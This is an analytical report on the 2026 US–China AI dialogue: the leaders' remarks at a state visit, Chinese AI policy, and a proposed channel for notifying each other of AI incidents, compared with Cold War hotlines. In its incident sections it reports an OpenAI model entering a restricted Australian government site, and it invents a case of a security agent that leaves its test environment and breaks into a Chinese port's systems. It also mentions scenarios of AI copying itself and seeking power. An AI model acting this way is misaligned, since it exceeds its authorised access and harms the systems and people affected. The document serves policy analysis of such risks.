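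Other analysts thought the modest steps were valuable. Some told the Associated Press that working groups could stop problems between the two powers from escalating. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as "an effort to make that stability more durable and institutionalized". He was talking about the whole summit, including its military side, and did not single out the AI dialogue.

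The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, makes the case for AI talks in particular. Its paper *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) acknowledges that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, but argues that the two governments need "a habit of talking" before a crisis comes. Regular meetings would let officials learn whom to call and how the other government uses basic terms, which are hard to work out during an emergency.

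On 28 September, China's government also spoke well of dialogue with the United States, calling it an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to the Anadolu news agency report *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (The Express Tribune, 2026). That description doesn't mention reducing AI's dangers. For the American side, Berkowitz saw the agreement as an acknowledgement that China is a serious competitor, even though Trump has said that beating it matters most.

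The sceptics and the optimists disagree mainly about whether meetings are useful before there is anything substantive to sign, not about what the governments agreed. The closest precedent, the talks that Biden and Xi agreed to in 2023, supports the sceptics' view. Those talks also had both presidents' support, but they ended after one session without a decision.

The 2026 dialogue started from a somewhat better position than the one after Geneva, when neither government announced a date for another meeting. This time both named a month for a meeting. They also described the purpose of the talks in the same words, which should make it harder for either to claim later that it agreed to something else.

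But the two governments promised only to exchange views. Neither has to disclose a dangerous capability or give up a planned system, so the promise is weak evidence that either would accept a real constraint. Neither committed to anything after November, so the dialogue could lapse after its second session without either breaking its promise.

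## How Xi and Trump spoke about AI during the state visit

Most of the two presidents' recorded remarks on AI date from Thursday 24 September. Early that morning, Trump wrote in a social media post about AI that he wanted to leave things as they were. Xi called for AI to stay under human control, first at the arrival ceremony and again in the Oval Office.

### What Xi said

At the arrival ceremony inside the White House, Xi called both countries "leading nations in artificial intelligence", according to the full text in Xinhua's *Xi's remarks at arrival ceremony at the White House* (2026). He said they had the ability and the responsibility "to develop and manage AI for good" and to ensure that its development "is always under human control". The speech contained two sentences on AI, in a passage on cooperation, between a request for fair treatment of Chinese companies in the United States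 and an offer of more help against drugs.

Xi's Chinese wording was 发展好、管控好人工智能, roughly "develop AI well and control it well", according to a state television text that the financial news site Wallstreetcn reprinted. Chinese officials often use the verb 管控 for keeping risks or disputes in check. Xi was pairing development with control, as Chinese policy documents on AI usually do. The official English blurs this by using "for good", which suggests that he was talking about worthy purposes.

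Later in the speech, he said that competition between the two countries should be "a race of catching up with one another", not a wrestling match with a winner and a loser. He was describing the whole relationship, but the image suits AI particularly well because China is catching up with the United States in that field.

The talks in the Oval Office lasted about 90 minutes. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) covers AI in a separate paragraph between those on trade and Taiwan. Xi told Trump that the two countries might compete in AI but had more reason to cooperate, and that they should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". He suggested that they continue their dialogue, exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, and "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". The paragraph adds that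 "AI must be kept under human control".

The word "must" is probably a translator's choice. In Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026), an account of the same meeting, Xi says the two sides "should maintain human control over AI technologies". Neither version defines human control or proposes a way to keep it.

At Geneva in 2024, the United States complained about China's misuse of AI. During the state visit, Xi spoke of the two countries preventing misuse together and did not name who might be responsible for it. His position is close to Bessent's aim for the talks.

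Xi did not return to AI in public that evening. His toast, printed in full in Xinhua's *Xi's remarks at state dinner held by Trump at the White House* (2026), does not mention it. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026) also does not mention AI in its account of the presidents' conversation over tea on Friday.

### Wang Yi's summary

Foreign Minister Wang Yi briefed reporters after Xi left Washington. His summary, reported in Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), differs from the ministry's account of the talks. On Thursday, the ministry had attributed the line about using each other's strengths to Xi, but Wang attributed it to both presidents. Wang also said the two leaders had "agreed to make good use of AI dialogue mechanisms" and to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI together. In the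 ministry's account, Xi said the two sides could work together to prevent this.

Neither the list of eight outcomes published by Wang's own ministry nor the White House fact sheet includes anything about preventing misuse, though Trump may well have agreed to it during the conversation. The only one of Xi's suggestions that appears in both texts is the mildest, to keep talking and exchange views on risks and benefits. His call for human control is in neither text, nor is it in the published summary of Wang's briefing.

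Wang also said that China takes "fairness" in the new description of the relationship to include "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage". He did not apply this to AI, but it is hard to reconcile with an American policy of staying ahead in the technology.

### What Trump said

Trump announced on Truth Social, his social media platform, that "Super Intelligence" would be a big topic that day. "I want to leave it exactly where it is," he wrote. "That is China's position also. Our guardrail is the DOJ [US Department of Justice]!" *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reproduces the post.

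Trump did not explain what "it" was. Mills took him to mean the regulation of advanced AI. Bloomberg, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), understood him to expect no guardrails from the summit. The Associated Press, in Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026), took the last sentence to suggest that the American legal system would keep the technology in check. Together, these readings suggest that Trump thought existing law was enough and did not want to negotiate new limits with China.

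The Justice Department is an odd guardrail for the problem Bessent had been describing, because it mostly acts after somebody has broken the law and can seldom arrest a hacker who stays in China. Still, Trump's post did not contradict the incident channel that his government announced the next day, because a government can agree to warn another about accidents without regulating any company.

The post was consistent with what Trump had said earlier that month. On 14 September, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax’...* (September 2026). On 22 September, two days before the talks, he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would encourage the technology rather than rein it in. He also said the country would reject any global mechanism to control AI, according to Stan.

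The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describes Trump as arguing for "unfettered development" of AI to keep the American edge. He was more diplomatic at the arrival ceremony, where he said that he and Xi would discuss security, technology and AI, and spoke of their "common interests".

#### Whether China shared Trump's position

Trump claimed that China also wanted to leave AI where it was. Within hours, Xi cast doubt on that claim by calling for human control of AI. The Business Times saw "some openness to setting boundaries" in Xi's remarks and contrasted it with Trump's resistance.

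The claim was partly right, though, if "guardrails" means an international agreement that restrains the leading developers. Neither president proposed one in Washington, and Xi did not ask for a limit on how powerful models may become, a pause in training or a common rule on testing. Al Jazeera's *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reports that both leaders had rebuffed recent calls from within the American technology industry to slow development. Trump was wrong if the word means domestic regulation, because China had been regulating AI for years.

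#### What China reported Trump as saying

Trump sounds much more worried about AI in the Chinese accounts than he does on Truth Social. According to China's readout, he told Xi that "AI concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should maintain their dialogue and cooperate more. Xinhua's report of the talks matches the readout, but it is also a Chinese state account, so it isn't independent confirmation. The White House had not published its own readout by Friday morning, as Stan pointed out at the time.

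Trump could have said this, since he can believe that AI matters enormously and still consider the talk of catastrophe a hoax. But a government summarising the other side's remarks tends to choose the ones it likes, and often rephrases them in its own style. The sentence is weak evidence that Trump had changed his mind about the danger.

Trump's own post on Friday was mainly about the term "super intelligence". He wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it and that everyone at the previous night's dinner had agreed. The guests included Elon Musk, who sat at the presidents' table, and Jeff Bezos. "Seemed to like" is much weaker than the agreement the White House announced late on Friday, and it supports the guess that Xi had merely been polite about the term.

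Greer was more restrained than either president. On Friday morning he told Al Jazeera that setting up channels of communication on AI was one of the main challenges for the two governments. He said the meeting had brought "no specific new AI developments", which is consistent with Trump wanting no change and Xi asking for nothing specific.

### The Chinese policy behind Xi's words

Most of Xi's wording on AI in Washington had already appeared in the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of China's principles for the world's use of AI that he announced in October 2023. In both, he called for a "people-centered" approach, for developing AI for good, and for keeping AI under human control at all times. He was repeating established policy rather than reacting to Claude Mythos Preview or any other event in 2026.

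The policy has four main ideas.

Chinese documents nearly always pair development with security. In a speech published by Fudan University, the speaker compares them to "the two wings of a bird" and quotes Xi on the need to "ensure that AI remains under human control at all times". The speech also sets a goal of a fully "intelligent economy and intelligent society" by 2035. In this view, safety is a condition for using AI everywhere, not a reason to build it more slowly.

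**AI as a public good.** China argues that all countries should share the benefits of AI and that richer countries should help poorer ones acquire it. The UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on this in July 2024. The argument appeals to governments that fear depending on a few American companies, and it creates a market for Chinese models, many of which anyone can download.

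**Opposition to technological blockades.** The 2023 initiative opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI and the use of monopolies and coercive measures to disrupt supply chains. It does not name the United States, but American chip controls are the obvious target. China's commerce ministry was blunter on 9 September 2026, two weeks before the visit, when it responded to a US accusation that China was engaged in distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to a headline on Wallstreetcn, the ministry called the accusation a way of pursuing technological hegemony and a monopoly on computing power.

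The initiative supports discussions at the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a separate World AI Cooperation Organization, which Xi promoted at that autumn's APEC summit in South Korea and launched in July 2026. Developing countries have a seat in either institution, but not in talks between Washington and Beijing.

#### What Xi left out in Washington

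Xi used the first idea almost unchanged, but his published remarks contain only faint versions of the second and third. He wanted AI to "serve the progress of humanity" but did not ask the United States to share it with poorer countries. He did not mention chips or export controls in connection with AI, though he was probably referring to them politely when he asked that the two countries not "guard against each other" and when he hoped for the fair treatment of Chinese companies.

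The fourth idea is missing, as neither the United Nations nor the new organization comes up in the speech, the toast or the readout's paragraph on AI. Xi may have mentioned them privately, since a readout covers only part of what was said. But Trump had rejected any global mechanism two days earlier, so asking him to support one would have achieved little except a public refusal. Xi kept to the parts of Chinese policy that Trump would not have to dispute.

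### Two readings of Xi's call for human control

Xi may be worried that people could lose control of AI. He may also, or instead, be using the subject to slow down the United States and to look responsible to other countries. China's actions at home provide some evidence on both possibilities.

#### The evidence that the worry is real

Xi has expressed similar concerns to Chinese officials. In April 2025, he told a Political Bureau study session that AI brought unprecedented risks and opportunities. He called for systems to monitor the technology, warn of dangers early and respond to emergencies.

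Chinese specialists have also written explicitly about loss of control. China's cybersecurity standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. It lists as a possibility the type of scenario that Trump called a hoax, in which a future AI acquires resources by itself, copies itself and tries to take power from humans.

A commentary published by Fudan University calls preventing AI risks a shared issue that "may transcend bilateral geopolitical interests". It says the dangers are not distant and that no country can remain immune. It is weaker evidence than the other two, because a Chinese university writing about relations with Washington is unlikely to depart far from official policy. But it indicates that the concern extends beyond Xi's speeches.

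China also has binding national rules. Since August 2023, they have applied to companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public, and companies whose services could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. The United States had no equivalent federal licensing system for Trump to leave "exactly where it is".

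#### What the rules are for

This evidence is limited because the binding rules mostly deal with a different danger. The 2023 regulations are designed to stop chatbots from saying things the Communist Party does not want the public to read. They require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that threatens the state. They also exempt companies and institutes that develop models without offering them to the public, so they would not cover a model that escaped its developers' control during training or internal use.

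The framework that does discuss loss of control is voluntary, and China still lacks a direct counterpart to the American testing centre. If China's government mainly feared losing control of its most capable models, it would presumably have addressed these gaps first.

Meanwhile, China has been pushing to adopt AI quickly. In August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets of 70 per cent adoption for AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Agents carry out tasks with less supervision than chatbots, so it is harder for humans to stay in control of them. Xi has also encouraged open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release.

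These contradictions suggest that Xi means something broader by "human control" than AI safety researchers do. Researchers worry about a system that stops obeying anyone, while the Communist Party also considers AI out of control when it obeys the wrong people. Most of China's enforceable rules address that second concern. The contradictions don't prove that Xi was insincere. American policy is full of similar ones, and the leaders of AI companies have warned of catastrophe while building larger models.

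#### The evidence for a tactical motive

Xi did not appear to be trying to slow the United States down. He did not propose a pause, a limit on computing power or any other measure that would have hindered the United States, as the leading country, more than China. He described competition as a race and did not suggest that anyone slow down.

Xi's request would do more to help China speed up. If the two countries stopped guarding against each other, Chinese companies could buy better chips and learn more from American models. This fits Chris McGuire's suspicion that China wants concessions from safety talks. The readout gives McGuire some support, because Xi's appeal for openness comes before his appeal for human control. But nothing China published shows Xi making one a condition of the other.

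The argument about standing abroad is stronger. Trump had told the whole UN that he would accept no global controls, and then told Xi's hosts and the world's press that the Justice Department was a sufficient guardrail. A single sentence about human control was enough to make Xi look cautious by comparison. The Business Times headline described Xi as urging safeguards and Trump as resisting curbs. Xi got this coverage without accepting any restriction on a Chinese company, and it helps his government, which is recruiting members for its own world AI organization.

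Xi's worry about AI is probably both sincere and diplomatically useful. The domestic record makes it unlikely that he invented the concern for Washington, but it gives much less reason to think he would hold back a Chinese model because of it. Better evidence would be a binding Chinese rule requiring developers to test for dangerous abilities before using a model internally, or an offer to show American officials the results of such tests. Xi brought neither to the White House, and Trump did not ask for them in anything that either government published.

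## The communication channel for AI incidents

The incident channel began as an American proposal for a "notification mechanism", which Bessent put to He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. A day later, China had not said whether it accepted, as Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Trump had not yet approved the idea either, according to Fox Business' sources in Lawrence and Nitzberg's *Trump to decide whether to green light US-China artificial intelligence 'hotline' agreement* (2026). At the end of Xi's visit, the two governments each announced the channel in one sentence, without describing it. Berkowitz, reporting the White House announcement, noted that some people had likened the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War.

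In his next public remarks, Bessent said he planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would agree, as Brown (2026) reported on 3 October in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*. Both governments had announced a week earlier that they had already agreed, so Bessent may have meant the detailed procedures, which negotiators still had to work out. He also told Axios that the New York talks had covered AI agents that nobody controls, and cyber or biological attacks by non-state actors. These topics are the closest thing to an official list of what the channel might be for.

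Bessent was more specific on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He described a direct line on which either country could promptly warn the other of serious incidents involving its own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). According to the Reuters account in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the two sides had agreed to establish the line, which suggests that it was not yet working. *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), from China's state news agency, reports Bessent's remarks about the dialogue but does not mention the channel.

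In September, Bessent wanted notice of AI incidents that could affect national security, whoever caused them. In November, he spoke instead of each country reporting on its own models. The second version is narrower but more demanding, because the reporting country has to admit that something has gone wrong with one of its own models.

### Questions the two governments have to answer

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported on 17 November that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what should happen after an alert. Neither government appears to have published answers by early December.

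| Question | What officials have said | Public answer by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident? | Bessent: serious incidents involving a country's own models | No definition or threshold |
| Who decides to send an alert? | Nothing | None |
| Who staffs each end? | Nothing | None |
| How fast must an alert go out, and with how much detail? | Bessent: promptly | No deadline and no list of required details |
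| What may the receiver do with the information? | Nothing | None |
| How can the receiver tell a warning from a bluff? | Nothing | None |

The threshold for reporting an incident is the hardest part to agree on. If it is too low, officials will receive too many reports of ordinary hacking, and if it is too high, the channel will go unused. Governments could set it by damage, such as deaths or power cuts, or by behaviour, such as a model acting against its instructions. They could also consider whether the other side might mistake the event for an attack, in which case a harmless intrusion into a missile-warning network would matter more than an expensive one at a supermarket chain. EconoTimes summarises a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article in which Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond.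 He worries that one of them could misread a technical failure as an attack.

The two governments may also fear different things. Brown notes that China's spy chief warned in September of AI-driven "cognitive" warfare against the government. Chinese officials could therefore treat a large volume of hostile political content from an American model as a serious incident, while American officials would probably regard it as speech.

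Who staffs the channel affects how quickly news of an incident reaches the other country. Engineers at a company usually learn of a problem first, then its lawyers, then perhaps a government agency, and finally someone with the authority to notify a foreign government. The US State Department already runs a round-the-clock centre for nuclear notifications, but the US government's specialists in frontier models work at the Commerce Department. In China, the foreign ministry, the internet regulator and the police all have some claim to the role.

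A fast alert will also contain little reliable information, because investigators seldom understand an intrusion in the first few hours. The sender could start with a short message and add details later, but the details that help a victim most, such as which flaw the model exploited, also reveal what the model can do and how to repeat the attack. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

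If the receiver can use an alert to justify sanctions, prosecute the company's staff or publicly embarrass the sender, the sender will hesitate to send the next one. A promise to use the information only for defence would help, though nobody could check whether an intelligence agency kept it.

A government could bluff by passing off a deliberate hack as an accident, or by inventing a threat to make the other side shut down a useful system. An admission of fault is easier to believe than an accusation because it hurts the sender. It is less convincing if the receiver already knows about the intrusion, since a government caught spying also has reason to call it an accident.

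### Two AI incidents of 2026

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted part of an Australian government website containing statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI notified the agency responsible, Services Australia, 12 weeks later, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*. The company found no evidence that the model had reached any individual's records.

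In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises, explains that its models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation, and concedes that it should have responded better. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026) and said that it had sent its warning to a public inbox (Gulf News, *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’*, 2026). Emails and text messages cited in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that there were also delays in Canberra.

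Australia is a close American ally, and the intrusion seems to have done little harm. Even so, the warning took 12 weeks and went to the wrong place. Chinese officials would have had much more reason than Australian officials to be suspicious of an American model in one of their government's systems.

The other case did involve China. Bessent told Axios that Kimi, a Chinese model, had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, and that this had helped Chinese officials realise how powerful the technology was. Brown gives no further details, and Bessent was arguing for his own proposal at the time. If his account is right, the American side learned of a Chinese security problem through an American company. Bessent's November description does not fit this case well, because the US had something to report but the model involved was Chinese.

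### An invented example: an American agent in a Chinese port

The following case is invented. A software company in California is testing an AI agent that looks for security flaws. Late on a Friday, the agent leaves its test environment, finds a working password online and, though nobody told it to, enters the servers of a company that runs container terminals in eastern China. It copies some files and disrupts the software that schedules the cranes.

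1. An engineer notices the traffic on Saturday morning. The September agreement is between governments and places no duty on the company, which may prefer to investigate quietly for a few weeks.
2. Suppose the company calls Washington anyway. An official has to decide whether this is an incident. It fits Bessent's description, since an American model caused it, but "serious" has no agreed meaning. The official could reasonably treat it as a commercial dispute and leave it to the company's lawyers.
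3. Somebody sends the warning. The agreement comes closest to settling this step, because both governments have accepted that such a message should have a direct route. They have not said which office sends it or who will be awake to read it in Beijing.
4. The message needs content. The port operator would want to know when the agent got in, which network addresses it used and how to lock it out. The Americans might hesitate to describe the flaw it exploited if ports in the United States run the same software.
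5. Chinese officials have to decide whether to believe the message. Their technicians may already have found an intrusion from American addresses in a port that the navy would need in a war. They can compare the message with their own records, but a match proves only that the Americans know what happened. An attacker would know too. It would be more persuasive if the company stopped the agent at once and the technicians could see the intrusion end.
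6. The port operator wants compensation, and Chinese officials want to question the engineers. The agreement covers neither, nor does it stop China from publishing the warning as proof of American hacking. The two governments could discuss the case at the next session of the dialogue, if there is one.

The case would be harder if the agent ran on a Chinese open-weight model that the Californian company had downloaded for free. Bessent spoke in effect of incidents involving a nation's own models, which could mean either country here, because the model was developed in China and is used by an American company. The Chinese developer would probably not know that anything had happened, so a sensible rule would make the country where the operator is based responsible for the alert. Under that rule, neither China nor the United States would be responsible if the operator were in a third country.

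### Earlier hotlines and their record

The Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow is a precedent for this kind of channel. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, describes how slow diplomacy was during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The Soviet ambassador in Washington had to hand his telegrams to a messenger and hope that the man did not stop on the way. The two governments set up a direct link the next year. Despite the popular image of a red telephone, it carried text by teleprinter.

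Leaders used the Washington–Moscow hotline in a crisis during the Six-Day War of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, President Lyndon Johnson sent a message to Moscow explaining that the US aircraft heading towards it were only going to investigate. An AI channel would serve much the same purpose, letting one side explain a movement that the other might mistake for an attack. The hotline was less useful after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, because it could not ensure an honest answer. President Jimmy Carter used it to protest, and Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the Soviet troops, which Carter publicly called untrue.

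The 1963 US–Soviet hotline agreement did not specify which events the two governments had to report. Eight years later, in 1971, they agreed to notify each other immediately of nuclear accidents and unauthorised launches, and to announce some missile tests in advance.

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up nuclear risk reduction centres in Washington and Moscow. Al-Sayed (2026), a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, notes in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that people often cite the centres as a model for talks between adversaries, and thinks Trump and Xi could follow it if they avoid its limitations. The centres are designed for routine work. Their staff are on duty day and night and mostly pass on notices that treaties require, so each side knows that the equipment works and who is at the other end. In October 2016, the Obama administration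 used this channel to warn Russia against interfering with the US presidential election.

One limitation is that routine messages depend on the treaties that require them. Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty in 2023 and stopped sending the notifications the treaty required, although the line stayed open. Russia said it would still announce missile launches under an older agreement.

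The United States and China have had a direct line between their leaders since 1998 and a military line since 2008. The lines have a mixed record. On 1 April 2001, a US Navy surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island, where China held them for 11 days. By American accounts, Chinese officials did not take the US embassy's calls for hours. In February 2023, just after shooting down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers. China declined and later blamed the Americans for creating the wrong atmosphere.

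But Chinese officials have sometimes answered. Ruhl cites reports that the military line helped in 2020, when the Chinese armed forces feared a surprise American attack before the presidential election. General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, allegedly assured his Chinese counterpart that he would call before any US attack. Ruhl also warns that nobody outside government can measure how well hotlines work, because most messages are secret.

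The precedent closest in subject, a China–US hotline on cybercrime, is also the least encouraging. Barack Obama and Xi announced it on 25 September 2015 as part of a new dialogue on cybercrime. Police and security officials were to use it when one country was unhappy with the other's response to a request for help. The hotline opened in 2016, and in 2017 the Trump administration folded the dialogue into a new one, which met once. There is no well-known case in which the hotline defused a dispute. It had a definite job, named departments and the support of both presidents, so these would not guarantee that the AI channel lasts.

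### Proposals for notification between the two countries

Ruhl published his proposal in June 2024, three weeks after the Geneva talks. He wanted a line for both civilian and military AI, or at least an agreement to discuss AI incidents on the existing lines. In one of his scenarios, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and US officers call to explain that whatever it does next is unintended. In another, China discovers that a laboratory in a third country has built an AI that is buying up assets and probing critical infrastructure, and the two countries have minutes to act.

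He also suggested rules like those of 1971, under which each country would announce major training runs and new military systems that use AI. This would go much further than accident warnings, because a rival would learn when a company was about to make progress. Bessent has not suggested going that far.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, made the most detailed proposal shortly before the New York talks. They want a standing body with four tasks:

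- agreeing on definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents
- sharing information routinely
- setting procedures for notification
- reviewing incidents together afterwards

A coordinating group would oversee smaller groups of technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and industry representatives. Existing defence channels would handle physical military incidents. The model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. Godek and Elmgren conclude from such precedents that dialogues survive when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit.

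The maritime meetings proposed as a model for an AI body give reason for caution as well as encouragement. China suspended them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they resumed in 2024. An AI body modelled on them could last for decades and still be unavailable in the tense months when officials most needed it.

Other proposals from around the time of the summit are less detailed but have similar aims. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommends a way to define urgent safety concerns. ChinaTalk's *how trump and xi can do ai safety* would start with easy information sharing in a working group and build to closer cooperation. The experts in The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* want a hotline for incidents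 with autonomous AI and human control over consequential cyberattacks. In Beijing, Tsinghua CISS, a university centre for security studies, has cited the growing number of incidents with frontier systems as a reason for both governments to move quickly.

A crisis channel has support even among people who oppose regulating AI. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market Washington think tank R Street, endorses such channels because they would not constrain American developers, but warns against letting the talks move towards enforceable limits. That support makes a channel easier to agree on than almost anything else in the dialogue, which may be why the two governments started there.

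### Whether anyone would answer, and whether companies would tell

One objection to the channel is that Chinese officials did not pick up the phone when a plane came down in 2001 or a balloon in 2023, so there is little reason to expect them to do so for an AI incident. Ruhl accepts this history but concludes from it that the two countries need to practise using hotlines before a crisis. Kelly and colleagues similarly argue for making a habit of talking.

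One likely cause of the silence is that the officials who staff the line may not dare to speak before their leaders have agreed on a position. Exchanging test messages every week would give staff practice, and permission to acknowledge a warning on their own would mean they didn't have to wait. A written alert is also easier to receive than a call between ministers, because someone only has to read it.

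Practice would not help if a government deliberately stayed silent. In 2023, China had something embarrassing to explain and chose not to discuss it. The AI channel, as Bessent describes it, depends on the embarrassed party making contact first, so the most likely failure is that this party never sends an alert.

Companies could cause the same failure. A government cannot warn anyone about an incident it has not heard of, and a developer that reports one risks lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation. OpenAI said nothing to Australia for 12 weeks, which is a fair indication of what to expect without a strict deadline. Bessent told Axios that the US government's reviews of models were voluntary and that the people at the laboratories had to accept responsibility. When Ruhl wrote, Joe Biden's 2023 executive order still required companies to tell the government about their largest training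 runs, but Trump revoked it in January 2025.

The usual answer is to require companies to report serious incidents to their own government within hours and to protect those that do from some of the consequences. Victims also detect intrusions themselves, so if a company stays quiet, a foreign government may discover the incident first and assume the worst. Both governments therefore have a reason to want early reports from their own companies, whatever they decide to tell each other. Neither has publicly linked the incident channel to such a reporting rule.

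## The November round and the Shenzhen meeting

According to the September texts, the two governments would hold another exchange on AI in November. Neither appears to have announced one by early December, although Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the eight weeks before that meeting, officials on both sides described what they wanted from the dialogue, and trade negotiators from the two countries stayed in contact about other matters.

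### Wang Yi's call for joint rules

On 23 October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi called on the two countries to develop and govern AI together. He was speaking in Xiongan, a new city in Hebei province, to two private Americans who had come for a forum on global governance that China was hosting there: John L. Thornton, co-chair of the Asia Society's board of trustees, and Thomas L. Friedman, a columnist for The New York Times.

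Most of what Wang said repeated Xi's remarks at the White House a month earlier. According to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026), he said both countries had the ability and the duty to keep AI under human control. But he also wanted them to "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", which Xi had not asked for in his published remarks in Washington.

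Joint work on global rules would go well beyond the exchange of views that the two governments had promised. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had also ruled it out in September, when he wrote that dialogue must not drift towards global governance. Under that rule, American officials could listen to a Chinese presentation on the subject but could not negotiate over it.

At a briefing on 28 September, a reporter suggested that the new bilateral talks were closer to the American model and asked whether China, which prefers to work through the United Nations, had changed its position. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that the UN should still be the "main channel" and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States, as Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026) reports. Wang's remark in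 Xiongan may show how Beijing hopes to combine the two, by first discussing rules with Washington that other countries would later adopt.

No American official appears to have answered Wang in public, and the administration had no need to, since he was restating Chinese policy to visitors. Xinhua reported that Thornton and Friedman, neither of whom speaks for the US government, hoped the two countries would cooperate more on AI and "provide important public goods for the world". Wang had just used the same term, "public good", for one of Xi's initiatives, so the wording may be Xinhua's rather than theirs.

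### Contacts between the governments before Shenzhen

Stan (2026) reports in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* that Bessent raised the incident warning system again on 3 October. Outside government, specialists met at the Brookings Institution in early October to discuss how the dialogue could work in practice, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

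The known official contacts that followed were about trade. In the first week of November, Greer and He Lifeng spoke by video. Greer's office said he had pressed China for "concrete actions" on its earlier promises about farm purchases, rare earths and other critical minerals. China complained about American trade restrictions. Sedensky (2026) reports both accounts in the Associated Press article *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* and does not list AI among the subjects.

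On 13 November, officials held the first meeting of the Board of Trade, also by video. China's commerce ministry disclosed the meeting six days later and said that a working group on agriculture would meet soon (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The September summit had therefore led to a documented trade meeting within seven weeks.

China's foreign ministry was still cautious about the presidents' meeting a few days before it took place. EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* (2026) reported on 16 November that spokesperson Mao Ning had called for international cooperation on AI governance and said Beijing was in contact with Washington about a possible summit.

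### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue on 10 November, at the annual gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times, which carried a Reuters report on his prepared remarks, said that besides the incident channel, he expected the governments to discuss best practices for testing advanced models before companies release them and ways to keep "human judgment firmly in command".

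Two governments can compare how they test models without sharing the models or the results. This is more specific than a general discussion of risks and benefits, because each side has to describe its own testing. Singer had recommended a similar exchange in May.

The comparison could still be awkward, because the American tests are voluntary and China's compulsory assessments mainly cover political content. American officials asking about Chinese best practice might hear much more about what chatbots are allowed to say than about the damage they could do to a power grid, though they would at least learn how much the two systems differ.

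Bessent's second subject, human judgment, resembled Xi's call for AI to stay under human control. Neither government's September text had included that call, and Trump had shown no interest in it. Bessent, who led the American side of the talks, may have listed the subject seven weeks later because of what Chinese officials had said in private, or simply because nobody objects to the phrase. Like Xi, he did not explain in the reported remarks how people would stay in command.

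He warned that the two countries "should harbor no illusions about the differences" between them, that their interests would "not always coincide", and that their approaches to every challenge would not always converge. He also expected that they would need to discuss "new areas of risk management" as the technology advanced. Since he was about to fly to China with the president, the warning was probably meant both for Beijing and for Americans who feared that he would concede too much.

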